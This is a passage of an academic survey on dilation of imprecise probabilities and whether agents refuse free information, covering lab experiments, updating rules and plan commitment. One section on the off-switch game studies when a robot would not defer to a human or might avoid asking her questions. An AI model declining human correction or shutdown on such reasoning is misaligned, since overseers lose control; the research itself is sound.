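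A stronger principle, Identity Reflection, requires the agent to adopt the expert's whole credal set, supposing that set is the expert's. Agents satisfy this too with respect to their informed selves, but it prevents them from deferring to experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose there are three possibilities, each of three scientists gives a different one a probability of 0.8, and the expert is whichever scientist is most accurate. If you learned who the expert was, you should become certain of the possibility that scientist favors, although the expert gives it only 0.8. Molinari prefers Strong and Weak Total Trust because they allow deference in cases like this.

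| Rule | Refusal of free information | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with one fixed member | Excludes | Good's theorem |
| Maximin | Requires | Urn case |
| Highest expected utility | Requires | Urn case with the stakes reversed |
| Weighted average of lowest and highest | Requires | Urn case, with a weight of 0.8 on the lowest |
| Minimax regret | Requires | Ellsberg's urn with unequal prizes |
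| Maximality | Permits | Urn case, if the agent has no probabilities for her later choices |
| E-admissibility | Permits | Urn case, on the same condition |
| E-admissibility with a least informative tie-break | Excludes if she keeps the same member, otherwise can require | Urns with twelve black marbles and eight white |

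## Do people or artificial agents in fact avoid such information?

In economists' laboratory experiments, some people give up money to avoid betting with information that dilates, but the results differ on how common this is and whether dilation explains it. A person is ambiguity averse if she prefers a bet with known odds to a similar bet with unknown odds, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn. The maximin rule produces this preference and, when combined with member-by-member conditioning, also predicts that an ambiguity-averse person will value a bet less once the probability of winning has dilated.

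### A message that may be false

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, built a laboratory version of the coin case. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds fifty balls of each of two colours, and a subject wins $20 if she bets on the colour drawn. Before she bets, the computer draws a chip from a bag that holds two colours of chip in an unknown proportion, and then reports the ball's colour to her. One colour of chip makes the computer report the true colour, and the other makes it report the wrong one.

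Whichever colour the report names, the probability of red dilates from exactly 1/2 to a range such as [0.2, 0.8], depending on how reliable the report might be. Blue then has the same range, so a maximin subject should value the bet less. If she cares only about her average winnings, her price for it should fall from $10 to $4.

Shishkin and Ortoleva ran their experiment in 2019 with 91 Princeton undergraduates, who earned about $35 each on average. Subjects compared each bet with a list of sure amounts from $0 to $20. A subject's price for a bet was the amount at which she switched from the bet to the money. She priced a bet without a report and a similar bet with one. She also chose whether to receive a report when doing so would change the $20 prize by some amount between −$5 and $5. One randomly chosen answer determined her payment. To measure ambiguity attitudes, Shishkin and Ortoleva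 compared her prices for bets on a half-and-half urn and an urn of unknown composition. By this measure, 35 of the 89 subjects they analysed were ambiguity averse, 37 neutral and 17 ambiguity seeking.

Among the averse subjects, 57% gave the same price for the bet with and without the report, 31% gave a lower price with it and 11% a higher one. Asked to value the report itself, 51% valued it at zero and 37% valued it negatively. That 37% is not clear evidence of the behavior the theory predicts, because 43% of the neutral subjects also valued the report negatively, and dilation gives them no reason to. By contrast, 59% of the ambiguity-seeking subjects raised their price for the bet when they had the report. The published paper, *Ambiguous information and dilation* (2023), has the same main result.

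This counts against maximin with member-by-member conditioning as a description of most ambiguity-averse people, though it doesn't show whether maximin or the conditioning rule is at fault. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that their subjects may update in some other way, or may ignore reports that would only make a bet look worse. Subjects can easily ignore the report here by continuing to think of the urn as half red and half blue. But the ambiguity-averse subjects didn't ignore every report. When the bet was on an urn of unknown composition, where the theory makes no general prediction, about half of them changed their price, and most of those raised it.

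A subject could also protect herself by tossing a coin to choose a colour, since she would then win with probability 1/2 however reliable the report was. But this would work equally well for a bet on the unknown urn, and half of the averse subjects priced that bet at least $2.50 below the same bet on the half-and-half urn. They seem not to have thought of tossing a coin, or not to have trusted it.

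### Information that is certainly true

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, found much more avoidance. They used an urn containing 21 balls. Five are green and numbered 1, five are blue and numbered 2, and the other eleven are either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, in an unknown proportion. A bet on "1 or 2" therefore wins with probability 10/21, and a bet on "3 or 4" with probability 11/21.

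Suppose a subject learns that the ball is green. The bet on "3 or 4" now wins only if the number is 3, which has a probability between 0 and 11/16, and the bet on "1 or 2" wins with a probability between 5/16 and 1. The ranges are the same if the ball is blue. Both events dilate, although nobody doubts the information.

In late 2019, 115 people in Heidelberg chose a bet on one such urn without knowing the colour of the ball. The bet paid €10 if it won and €4 if it lost. The subjects also chose a bet on a second urn with the same description, after the experimenters had drawn a ball from it and announced its colour. This bet paid 50 cents more whether it won or lost. The subjects then chose which bet to keep, and 62% kept the one without the information. Of the 39 ambiguity-averse subjects, 77% did so. Confidence fell more from the uninformed choice to the informed one among the subjects who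 gave up the 50 cents than among the others.

The maximin rule can explain choices like these. An agent who has no idea how the eleven balls are divided would value the uninformed bet €1.27 above the informed one, before the bonus. If she were sure that between four and seven balls were numbered 3, the difference would be €0.48, and the bonus would be just enough to make her take the informed bet.

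But 37 of the 68 neutral subjects also gave up the 50 cents, and they account for more than half of all refusals. Aversion to unknown odds makes refusal more common, but something else must explain much of it.

The timing is also a problem, because the experimenters announced the colour before handing out the decision sheets, so nobody could avoid hearing it. The subjects were choosing between a bet with known odds and a slightly more generous bet with unknown odds, as in other Ellsberg experiments. A maximin agent might choose differently before the announcement. If she has no idea how the eleven balls are divided, she can predict that she will bet on "1 or 2" whichever colour she hears. That lowers her chance of winning from 11/21 to 10/21, which costs her 29 cents on average, less than the 50-cent bonus that comes with the information. Under sophisticated choice, she should therefore accept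 both, even though she would prefer the uninformed bet once she had heard the colour. The experiment shows that true information can make a bet less attractive, but not that people would pay in advance to avoid it.

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023), in *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, again report negative values for information and a correlation with ambiguity aversion. They attribute the negative values to the loss of a hedge, because the unknown numbers of green 3s and blue 4s no longer offset each other once the colour is known. They also report that neither a dislike of complexity nor information of unknown reliability reproduces their results.

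### Why the results differ

| | Averse | Neutral | Seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced the bet lower after a report that might be false | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Gave that report a negative value | 37% | 43% | 18% |
| Gave up 50 cents to keep the uninformed bet | 77% | 54% | 50% |

The kind of information probably explains part of the difference. People can ignore a report that might be false, but someone who learns that a ball is green can't easily go on counting the blue balls. This fits the later finding that information of unknown reliability doesn't reproduce the refusals. The form of the question may matter too. Subjects in Princeton could show that the report made no difference to them, while those in Heidelberg had to keep one bet or the other.

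In the first row of the table, averse subjects lowered their price ten times as often as neutral ones. This suggests that dilation affects some people, but the price for the half-and-half urn without a report is used to measure both aversion to unknown odds and the response to the report. A subject who sets that price too high by accident will seem averse, and will also seem to lower her price when she hears the report. As Shishkin and Ortoleva point out, this can exaggerate the effect the theory predicts, so it doesn't threaten their conclusion that most averse subjects didn't react.

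Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, ran two experiments in Japan, with 66 and 41 subjects. The subjects priced a bet on an urn of unknown composition, then priced it again after seeing a ball drawn and put back, though in the first experiment they only imagined the draw. Wada and Kato used a contamination class to predict that ambiguity-averse subjects would lower their price whichever colour was drawn. In the second experiment, 15 of the 21 ambiguity-averse subjects raised their price instead, and 17 of the 20 ambiguity-seeking subjects lowered theirs.

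This reversal may also come from errors in a price that the experimenters used twice. If a subject's first price for the unknown urn is too low, she will seem averse to ambiguity, and her next price will probably be higher. The prediction may rest on improper dilation, because a contamination class lets one draw depend on the other. If each member of the class should represent a fixed mixture of colours, the draws are independent. In the second experiment, subjects could have worked out the odds, since they knew how other participants had filled the urn at random.

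Wada and Kato see an indirect sign of dilation in the subjects' comments. Only one of the 41 said after the first draw that seeing the colour made prediction harder, but nine said so after the second. This could equally be ordinary confusion. Wada and Kato didn't ask what anyone would pay to see or avoid a draw. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener studied how people respond to unclear messages in *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (2022), but Shishkin and Ortoleva say the design can't test for dilation.

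### What behaviour shows about rationality

These experiments test whether the maximin rule describes what people do. Most people could be making a mistake in refusing free information, and the rule might still be good advice even if nobody refused it. People's choices would be more relevant to rationality if they stuck to them once they fully understood the problem.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, looked for this kind of evidence about ambiguity aversion in general. Their subjects' choices partly reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem. When the experimenters explained it further, the subjects' choices moved closer to what models of ambiguity aversion predict. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as evidence that people find such behaviour reasonable.

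But people can also understand a problem and still choose in a way that is hard to defend. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) offered 708 Americans a choice between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds that always had the higher chance of winning. Fifty-five percent took the bet with known odds, and Jabarian and Lazarus found that misunderstanding was not the main reason. The maximin rule can't explain this choice, since the other bet has higher expected utility under every member of the credal set. These people seem to dislike unknown odds even when those odds are certain to be better. Some of the refusals in Heidelberg may have the same cause, in which case they are weak evidence about maximin.

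A better test of whether people endorse paying to remain ignorant would be to offer them the information before anyone has heard it, and to point out that they could listen and then make the same bet anyway. If a subject still wanted to pay, it would be harder to attribute the payment to oversight.

### The off-switch game

For artificial agents, the question has come up in work on whether a machine would let a human switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what she wants. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide. Acting has value U for the human, and switching off has value 0.

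If the human knows U and chooses rationally, she will let the robot act when U is positive and switch it off when U is negative. The robot's three options are then worth

acting: E[U], switching off: 0, waiting: E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never worth less than either of the other options. If the robot thinks U is equally likely to be 3 or −1, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.5, the same values as betting at once and learning the urn in the first urn example. Waiting is like accepting free information about what the human wants, except that the human makes the later choice.

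The argument for waiting depends on the human choosing well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot can't always trust her to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sometimes errs and the robot already knows the value of each option. If she makes the better choice with probability p, waiting is worth p times the better value plus 1 − p times the worse one, so the robot should never wait. The paper also considers a human who can't compare two options of similar value. Waiting then has a set of possible values, much as later choices do in Bradley and Steele's treatment of maximality.

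In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth gives two reasons why an artificial agent might not defer to a human. First, the agent might not value learning. A maximin agent with a credal set, for example, will sometimes pay to avoid learning something. Second, even an agent that values learning might not be certain of learning what people prefer, for example because the human makes mistakes.

However, such an agent would still wait in the basic game. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is at least as good as the alternatives under every member of the credal set, and therefore under the maximin rule. Suppose a robot must decide whether to place the bet in the urn case on a human's behalf. If the human can see the marble, letting her decide is worth 1.5 under every member, compared with 1 for betting at once.

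The robot again refuses information if it has to make the later choice itself. If the human can tell it only which urn the marble came from, the robot is in the same position as the agent in the urn case and will give something up to avoid being told. A robot like this might therefore leave its off switch alone but avoid asking the human questions.

A robot can also have reasons not to defer that have nothing to do with credal sets. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which a robot acting optimally waits less often when the human has more information. All of these results concern idealized agents, so they don't show whether a trained system such as a language model would turn down information that dilates its probabilities.

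## Can a different way of updating remove the refusal?

In the urn case, conditioning every member of the credal set leads the maximin agent to decline a bet she had valued at 1. If she updated differently, she might still want the bet and have no reason to pay to avoid the information. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider avoiding dilation by changing the updating rule or by allowing only credal sets that can't dilate. Some versions of each remove the refusal, but they either make the agent turn down a good bet or make her later opinions depend on more than the evidence.

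### Dropping members that predicted badly

Under member-by-member conditioning, a member that gave the evidence a very low probability counts as much as any other, unless that probability was 0. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions those. It is one of the rules that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991) derive from axioms in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. A less strict rule, Alpha Cut, uses a threshold α between 0 and 1. It drops any member that gave the evidence a probability less than α times the highest given by any member. With α = 1, this is maximum-likelihood updating.

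These rules can help when the members disagree about how likely the evidence was. In Ellsberg's urn with equal prizes, the maximin agent would bet on "not red", but after hearing "not yellow" she switches to "not blue" because there might be no blue marbles. The member with no blue marbles gave "not yellow" a probability of only 1/3, while the member with no yellow marbles gave it a probability of 1. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the second member, on which "not red" still wins with probability 2/3, so she doesn't switch and has no reason to avoid the report. Alpha Cut has the same effect if α is above 1/2.

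In the urn case, however, a fair coin picks the urn, so every member gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. Because these probabilities are equal, neither rule drops any member, whatever α is. The probability of black still dilates to [0, 1], and the agent will still pay any fee below 1. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, reports that maximum-likelihood updating stops new information from spreading ambiguity in a model of trade over several dates, but the urn case shows that it doesn't always do so.

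In *Updating confidence in beliefs*, Hill (2022) proposes a rule that has member-by-member conditioning and maximum-likelihood updating as special cases. When the agent learns something new, she keeps the conditional beliefs she is more confident in and gives up those she is less confident in. The rule might help with the urns if she already trusted an even split of the marbles more than an extreme one. But she knows nothing about the split, and learning which urn the coin picked gives her no reason to trust some splits more than others.

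Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, give the agent credal sets about credal sets, partly to deal with dilation. They conjecture that as she adds levels, almost all members of the top-level set converge on a uniform distribution over the original set. In the urn case, the average of q under a uniform distribution is 1/2. An agent who used that average would value the bet at 1 on either urn and never refuse the information, but she would bet exactly like a precise agent with q = 1/2.

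Alpha Cut also has problems unrelated to dilation. Its supporters want it to prevent inertia, in which an agent who gives heads the whole interval from 0 to 1 still has that interval after a hundred heads in a row. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) examines the rule with α = 0.75. The first toss to land heads narrows the agent's interval to [0.75, 1], but another 199 heads don't change it. The first toss also has too much influence, because it eliminates members that gave heads a probability of 0.7, which wasn't a bad prediction.

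In Peden and colleagues' version of the rule, the agent also has separate intervals for heads and tails, and their lower probabilities can add up to more than 1. In one example, after three heads and one tail, her lower probability is about 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails. She will then pay 0.6 each for a ticket that returns 1 on heads and a ticket that returns 1 on tails, and lose 0.2 however the coin lands. In their simulations of repeated betting on a coin, an Alpha Cut agent did no better than one who conditioned every member of the credal set, and both did worse than a precise agent when the coin had an extreme bias.

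### Rules that narrow the interval

Other rules work directly with lower and upper probabilities. Caprio and Seidenfeld discuss two of them, the geometric rule and Dempster's rule:

geometric: L(E | H) = L(E and H) / L(H)

Dempster's: U(E | H) = U(E and H) / U(H).

Applying the same formula to "not E" and subtracting the answer from 1 gives the other end of the interval. For an experiment with two results and a certain class of credal sets, if either of the two rules dilates an event's interval, the other narrows it under both results. Gong and Meng (2021), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, also find that one rule can narrow an interval while another dilates it, and conclude that choosing an updating rule takes judgement.

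The earlier contamination class with ε at 0.1, where E and H are independent with probability 1/2 each under the best-guess function, shows the conflict. Dempster's rule widens the interval for E from [0.45, 0.55] to about [0.41, 0.59] under either result, just as member-by-member conditioning does. Under the geometric rule, L(E | H) = 0.225/0.45 = 0.5, and the upper end is 0.5 too, so the agent becomes perfectly precise whatever she learns. (Caprio and Seidenfeld also state that the geometric rule can't narrow an interval under every result of an experiment, but this example shows that it can.)

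Narrowing isn't obviously an improvement. The agent knows before the experiment that the geometric rule will bring her credence to exactly 1/2. If White's reflection argument has any force, her credence should already be 1/2.

In the urn case, both formulas give the same answer as conditioning. L(X) and U(X) are both 1/2, L(black and X) is 0, and U(black and X) is 1/2. The same figures hold for white and for urn Y, so the interval for black goes to [0, 1] on either urn under either rule. (The theorem about opposite effects doesn't cover this credal set, and strictly speaking Dempster's rule doesn't either.)

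Caprio and Seidenfeld also consider intentional forgetting. If an experiment has dilated an event, the agent can discard the result and return to her earlier interval. In the urn case, she would go back to 1/2 for black and take the bet. But suppose that before betting she learns that urn X holds only white marbles. If she has forgotten that the marble came from X, her probability for black stays at 1/2 and she takes a bet that is certain to lose 1. She could have avoided this loss if she had remembered.

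### Rectangular sets

The second strategy keeps member-by-member conditioning and changes the credal set. A set is rectangular with respect to an evidence partition if combining one member's probabilities for the results with any members' conditional probabilities given each result, possibly a different member for each, always produces a member of the set. The set in the urn case is not rectangular. One member (q = 0) assigns black a probability of 0 if the urn is X, and another (q = 1) assigns black a probability of 0 if the urn is Y, but no member does both.

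A rectangular set can't dilate an event on its own partition. Because the conditional probabilities combine freely, E can have its lowest conditional probability under every result at once. So

L(E) = min over p of [ Σ over H of p(H) L(E | H) ],

where p ranges over the set's probabilities for the results. An average can't be above all the numbers that go into it, so L(E | H) must be at least L(E) for at least one result. Dilation requires it to be lower for every result.

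The same property restores Good's theorem for the maximin rule. Let L(a | H) be the lowest expected utility of act a after H. If the agent chooses a without learning, its lowest expected utility is the minimum over p of Σ p(H) L(a | H). If she learns first, she will pick the best act by the maximin rule after each result, so learning is worth

min over p of [ Σ over H of p(H) × max over a of L(a | H) ].

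Under every result, the maximum is at least L(a | H) for any act a, so learning is never worth less than choosing now. The agent still assumes a separate worst case for each result, but this no longer hurts her, because her set allows all these worst cases to be true together.

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) derives rectangular sets from axioms, the central one being dynamic consistency. A maximin agent who satisfies these axioms has a rectangular set and conditions it member by member. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes how to make a set rectangular if it isn't already. It treats the members as experts and adds new ones to form the smallest rectangular set that contains the original.

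In the urn case, let x be the probability of black if the urn is X, and y the probability of black if it is Y. In the original set, y is always 1 − x. The repaired set contains every pair of values from 0 to 1. Before the agent learns which urn it is, the probability of black is (x + y)/2, which ranges from 0 to 1 in the repaired set, so the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3. She declines it whether or not she learns the urn. Learning and not learning are therefore both worth 0 to her, and she won't pay to avoid the information.

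The repair leaves her worse off. With the original set, she could have paid a fee of 0.4 to stay ignorant, taken the bet and expected 0.6 under every member. After the repair, she gets 0. The new set also contradicts what she knows about the marbles, because all twenty are white on the member with x = y = 0 and she knows that ten are black. Pedersen and Wheeler's improper dilation comes from leaving out something the agent knows, whereas here the omission prevents dilation.

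The repair also removes the difference between the two games in Grünwald and Halpern. If the bookie has as many white marbles as he likes, he can fill both urns with them before the coin toss, so he doesn't need to wait for the result.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers and operations researchers often accept this cost because rectangular sets make planning much easier. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states, and its current state and act determine the probabilities of its next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that these probabilities lie in some set, and looks for the policy with the best worst case. Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) applies rectangularity to this problem by letting the worst case vary freely from one state and act to another. The designer can then calculate the value V of each state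 from the values of the states that might follow it:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ over t of p(t) V(t) ].

Here P(s, a) is the set of possible probability functions for the next state t, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γ discounts later rewards.

If the sets for different states are linked, the designer can't find the worst case for each state separately. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that the problem is then NP-hard in general, which roughly means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The urns are linked because any black marble missing from one must be in the other. A rectangular model with one state for each urn can't represent this link, so the best choice under that model is to decline the bet.

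Some researchers restore part of the link by letting the probabilities in different states depend on a few shared factors. In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Julien Grand-Clément, Nian Si and Shengbo Wang argue that this gains little. They find that only rectangular models are tractable unless one restricts the rewards, and that under this restriction shared-factor models are equivalent to rectangular ones. A system that plans with a rectangular model has no reason to give up reward to avoid learning its state, but it may reject an option that is good under every possibility its designers take seriously.

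### Letting the plan choose the members

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the original credal set and change the updating rule. Their agent first finds the best plan by the maximin rule. After each result, she conditions only part of her credal set, which she chooses so that the act she planned is still among the best by the maximin rule.

In the urn case, the best plan is to bet whichever urn it is, which is worth 1 under every member of her credal set. If the urn is X, the bet is worth 4q − 1, which is negative for members with q below 1/4. Once she drops these members, the bet's lowest expected utility is 0, the same as declining. If the urn is Y, the bet is worth 3 − 4q, and dropping the members with q above 3/4 has the same effect. If she settles ties in favour of the plan, she will bet in both cases, so she gains nothing by paying to stay ignorant.

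The probability of black still dilates from 1/2 to [1/4, 1] on either urn, but the lower end of the interval is no longer low enough to make her decline.

Every member of the credal set gave the evidence the same probability, so the evidence gives her no reason to drop any of them. Which members she drops depends on the bet. If the bet had been reversed, losing 3 on black and winning 1 on white, she would have planned to decline for both urns. Declining after X satisfies the maximin rule with the whole credal set, so she could have kept every member. After learning that the urn is X, her interval for black is therefore [1/4, 1] with the original bet and [0, 1] with the reversed one.

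This could affect later choices. Suppose that after she learns the urn is X, someone unexpectedly offers her a bet that wins 4 on black and loses 1 on white, which is worth 5q − 1. If she had been considering the original bet, she would value this one at no less than 0.25 and accept it. If she had been considering the reversed bet, it might be worth −1 and she would decline it, even though she has the same evidence about the marbles in both cases.

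Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, give algorithms for updates of this kind and acknowledge that the updates depend on the available options or on the act that was best beforehand. This dependence is tolerable if the updated set is only a device for carrying out a plan, but much harder to accept if the set represents what she believes about the marbles. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends their approach to other decision rules, including a form of minimax regret.

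### Counting the branch that did not occur

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, use an update that gets the agent to bet without dropping any members of its credal set. The update belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice with sets of probability functions that they began publishing in 2020. They developed the theory partly for agents too small to have an exact model of their surroundings.

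When an infra-Bayesian agent learns a result e, she splits what each member p contributes into two parts. The first is p's probabilities for the states in which e is true, without scaling them up to add to 1. The second is a number b(p), which is the utility that p led her to expect from the other results, given what she would have done after them. She then ranks each act a by

min over p of [ Σ over h in e of p(h) u(a, h) + b(p) ],

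where u(a, h) is the utility of a in state h. (Kosoy and Appel also rescale the whole set at once, but this doesn't change the ranking.)

Suppose the urn is X, and the agent would have bet if it had been Y. The second part is then ½(3 − 4q), and betting on X is worth

½(4q − 1) + ½(3 − 4q) = 1

for every q. Declining is worth ½(3 − 4q), which might be as low as −½. So she bets, and for the same reason she bets if the urn is Y. She values learning the urn at 1, exactly as she values not learning it, and won't pay anything to avoid it.

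The member with q = 0 shows how this differs from ordinary conditioning. On that member, urn X has no black marbles and she will lose 1. Conditioning counts only that loss, while the infra-Bayesian update also counts the 3 she would certainly have won on urn Y.

Consistency follows from the formula. The value it gives an act after e is the value, before she learned anything, of the plan of choosing that act after e and leaving her other choices unchanged. So two acts rank the same after e as the corresponding plans did beforehand.

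However, the update preserves whichever plan she already has, even if it is the worse one. If she would have declined the bet on Y, then b(p) is 0 for every member. Betting on X might now be worth −½, and declining is worth 0, so she declines. Declining on both urns is therefore as stable as betting on both. To get the better result, she has to compare whole plans at the start, when betting on both is worth 1 and declining on both is worth 0.

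One might also object that money she would have won on Y is no use to her now. If urn X is full of white marbles, she will lose 1, with nothing to compensate her. The objection relies on what decision theorists call consequentialism (not the moral theory of that name), the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should matter to a choice. An infra-Bayesian can answer that learning which urn it was gave her no new reason to fear that the white marbles are in X. She counts both branches, so her worst case doesn't change with the result. An agent might also get the benefit by committing to the plan and conditioning in the usual way, but she would then have to act against her updated preferences.

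### Epstein and Le Breton's theorem

A rectangular set prevents the refusal only for the partition it was built for. Suppose the agent has the repaired set from the urn case, and someone offers her a bet on the urn instead of the colour. It wins 3 if the urn is X and loses 1 if it is Y. Every member gives X probability 1/2, so the bet is worth 1. But if she first sees that the marble is black, the probability of X becomes x/(x + y), which can be anything from 0 to 1. The range is the same if the marble is white. She would decline the bet either way, so she will pay any fee below 1 not to see the marble.

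She could enlarge her set again to make it rectangular for colour as well. It would then contain every probability function over the four combinations of urn and colour, and she would no longer believe that the coin is fair.

In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (1993), Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton prove a general result of this kind. Roughly, it concerns an agent who meets five conditions:

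1. She has a complete and transitive ranking of acts.
2. Replacing an outcome with a better one never makes an act worse.
3. Her choices reflect beliefs about which events are likelier. If she prefers a prize on A to the same prize on B, she does so whatever the prize is. This also holds after she learns something, and her new beliefs don't depend on what she would have received if she had learned something else.
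4. She can divide the possibilities so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.
5. Whatever event she learns, acts that differ only within that event rank the same afterwards as they did before.

By the theorem, a single probability function must then represent her beliefs, and she must update it by conditioning. She may still respond to known odds in an unusual way, so she need not maximize expected utility.

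Ellsberg's urn illustrates the central step. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". If the marble is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay the prize. Suppose someone with these preferences learns that the marble is not yellow. By the fifth condition, she must prefer red to blue if she was considering the first pair, and blue to red if she was considering the second. Whether she thinks red is more likely than blue would then depend on what yellow would have paid, which the third condition forbids. So she can't have both preferences. The same argument applied to every event forces her comparisons of likelihood to add up as probabilities do, and the fourth condition lets one assign exact numbers to them.

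The fifth condition has to cover every event. The usual credal set for Ellsberg's urn is rectangular for the partition "red" and "not red", so someone who could only learn whether the marble is red could keep both preferences and be consistent. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* makes the same point about Epstein and Schneider's theory. Their form of consistency is so strong that they had to limit the events an agent might learn to keep the theory from reducing to expected utility.

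| Updating rule | What the maximin agent does in the urn case | Condition she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Member-by-member conditioning | Pays any fee below 1 to stay ignorant, then bets | Consistency (5) |
| Maximum likelihood and Alpha Cut | The same | Consistency (5) |
| Geometric and Dempster's rules | The same | Consistency (5) |
| Conditioning a rectangular set | Declines the bet with or without the information | Consistency (5), except on the chosen partition |
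| Hanany and Klibanoff's rule | Learns the urn and bets | Beliefs that don't depend on forgone payoffs (3) |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Learns the urn and bets | Choices that don't depend on forgone payoffs (3) |

An agent can also give up the first condition, as she does under maximality. Zierhut finds that conditioning each member of the credal set guarantees dynamic consistency for agents who prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every member. In the urn case, such an agent prefers the plan of betting on both urns to declining on both, but after learning the urn she has no preference either way. The economist Truman Bewley, who developed this theory of choice, added that an agent should keep to her existing plan unless a change has higher expected utility under every member. She then bets on either urn, although she updates in the ordinary way and her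 probability for black has dilated to [0, 1].

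## Does committing to a plan in advance remove the refusal?

Bewley's advice to keep to an existing plan would also help the maximin agent, if she could follow it. If she could commit to any plan, she would never have reason to pay to avoid free information, because she could commit to a plan that ignores it.

### Why information can't hurt a committed agent

Suppose an agent could pay a fee f to avoid the evidence and then choose act a. She could instead learn the result and choose a whatever it is. The outcomes are the same except that she keeps the fee, so under every member of her credal set,

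value of "learn, then do a regardless" = value of "pay f, then do a" + f.

If she chooses among whole plans by the maximin rule, she will never pay to refuse the evidence, because an option whose expected utility is higher by f under every member of her credal set also has a lowest expected utility that is higher by f. If refusing costs nothing, learning is still at least as good, because it adds plans that use the evidence and removes none, and adding options can't lower the maximum. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, makes this argument for any agent with a complete and transitive ranking. Unlike Good's proof, it doesn't depend on how she updates.

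The urn case has four plans. In the table, q is again the probability that a member gives to black if the urn is X.

| Plan | Value under member q | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only on X | 2q − 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bet only on Y | 1.5 − 2q | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Under the maximin rule, the best plan is to bet whatever the result. An agent committed to this plan hears the result, bets anyway and keeps the 1. The information is worth nothing to her here, since her best plan ignores it. Without the commitment, she would have paid up to 1 to avoid hearing the result.

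In other cases, a committed agent gains from the information. Siniscalchi gives an example based on Ellsberg's urn, which holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow. Suppose the agent can choose between a prize of 1 if the marble drawn is blue and a prize of 1 if it is not, and can first learn whether it is yellow. Without the information, she picks "not blue", which wins with probability at least 1/3. With it, she could plan to pick "not blue" if the marble is yellow and "blue" otherwise. That plan wins whenever the marble is blue or yellow, so it wins with probability exactly 2/3.

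If she can't commit, she won't carry the plan out. After hearing "not yellow", she will worry that there are no blue marbles and pick "not blue". She will do the same after "yellow", so she ends up with the 1/3 she could have had without learning anything.

All this assumes that the agent cares only about the outcomes of a plan. Li (2015) studies agents who also care about how they receive information, and finds that they can dislike partial information even if they are dynamically consistent. The condition for this dislike is closely related to ambiguity aversion. Such an agent might prefer betting without the information to learning it and making the same bet whatever she learns, although the two always pay the same. But the information isn't free for her in Ahmed and Salow's sense, because she minds receiving it.

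### Permissive rules applied to plans

Under maximality, an agent who decides only after learning the urn may decline to bet whichever urn it is. This amounts to the plan of never betting, which has lower expected utility than always betting under every member of her credal set. Bradley and Steele say a decision rule would be seriously flawed if it permitted an act when a dominating one was available. Maximality never permits a dominated act at a single choice, but it can permit a dominated plan over several choices. They don't count this against the rule, because on their account of sophisticated choice the agent's options are the acts open to her now, not plans for the whole problem.

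If we instead apply maximality to plans, it excludes never betting but permits the other three plans, because each is best under some member. It also excludes paying, because paying a fee and then betting is worse under every member than learning and always betting. E-admissibility gives the same results, because neither paying nor never betting is best under any member.

The credal set stays as wide, and the probability of black still dilates to [0, 1]. But the agent meets Bradley and Steele's original requirement that she never pay to avoid free evidence, which is stronger than the one they settle for.

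Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, discuss a rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The rule determines which plans an agent's credal set permits, and she picks one of them, possibly using a further principle such as maximin, minimax regret or a moral constraint. Clifton and DiGiovanni say an agent with imprecise probabilities can use this rule and still be immune to sure losses.

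A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* asks whether the agent has to stick to the plan she picks. Alice, for example, might find the undominated plans at each step, pick one, take its next action, and then recalculate with her new beliefs. The commenter suspects that she will be dynamically inconsistent unless she can commit herself or always chooses from some earlier point of view.

According to the reply to the commenter, Alice should take the plans that are undominated under her present beliefs and exclude any that were dominated under her earlier ones. Without this extra step, she would probably be inconsistent.

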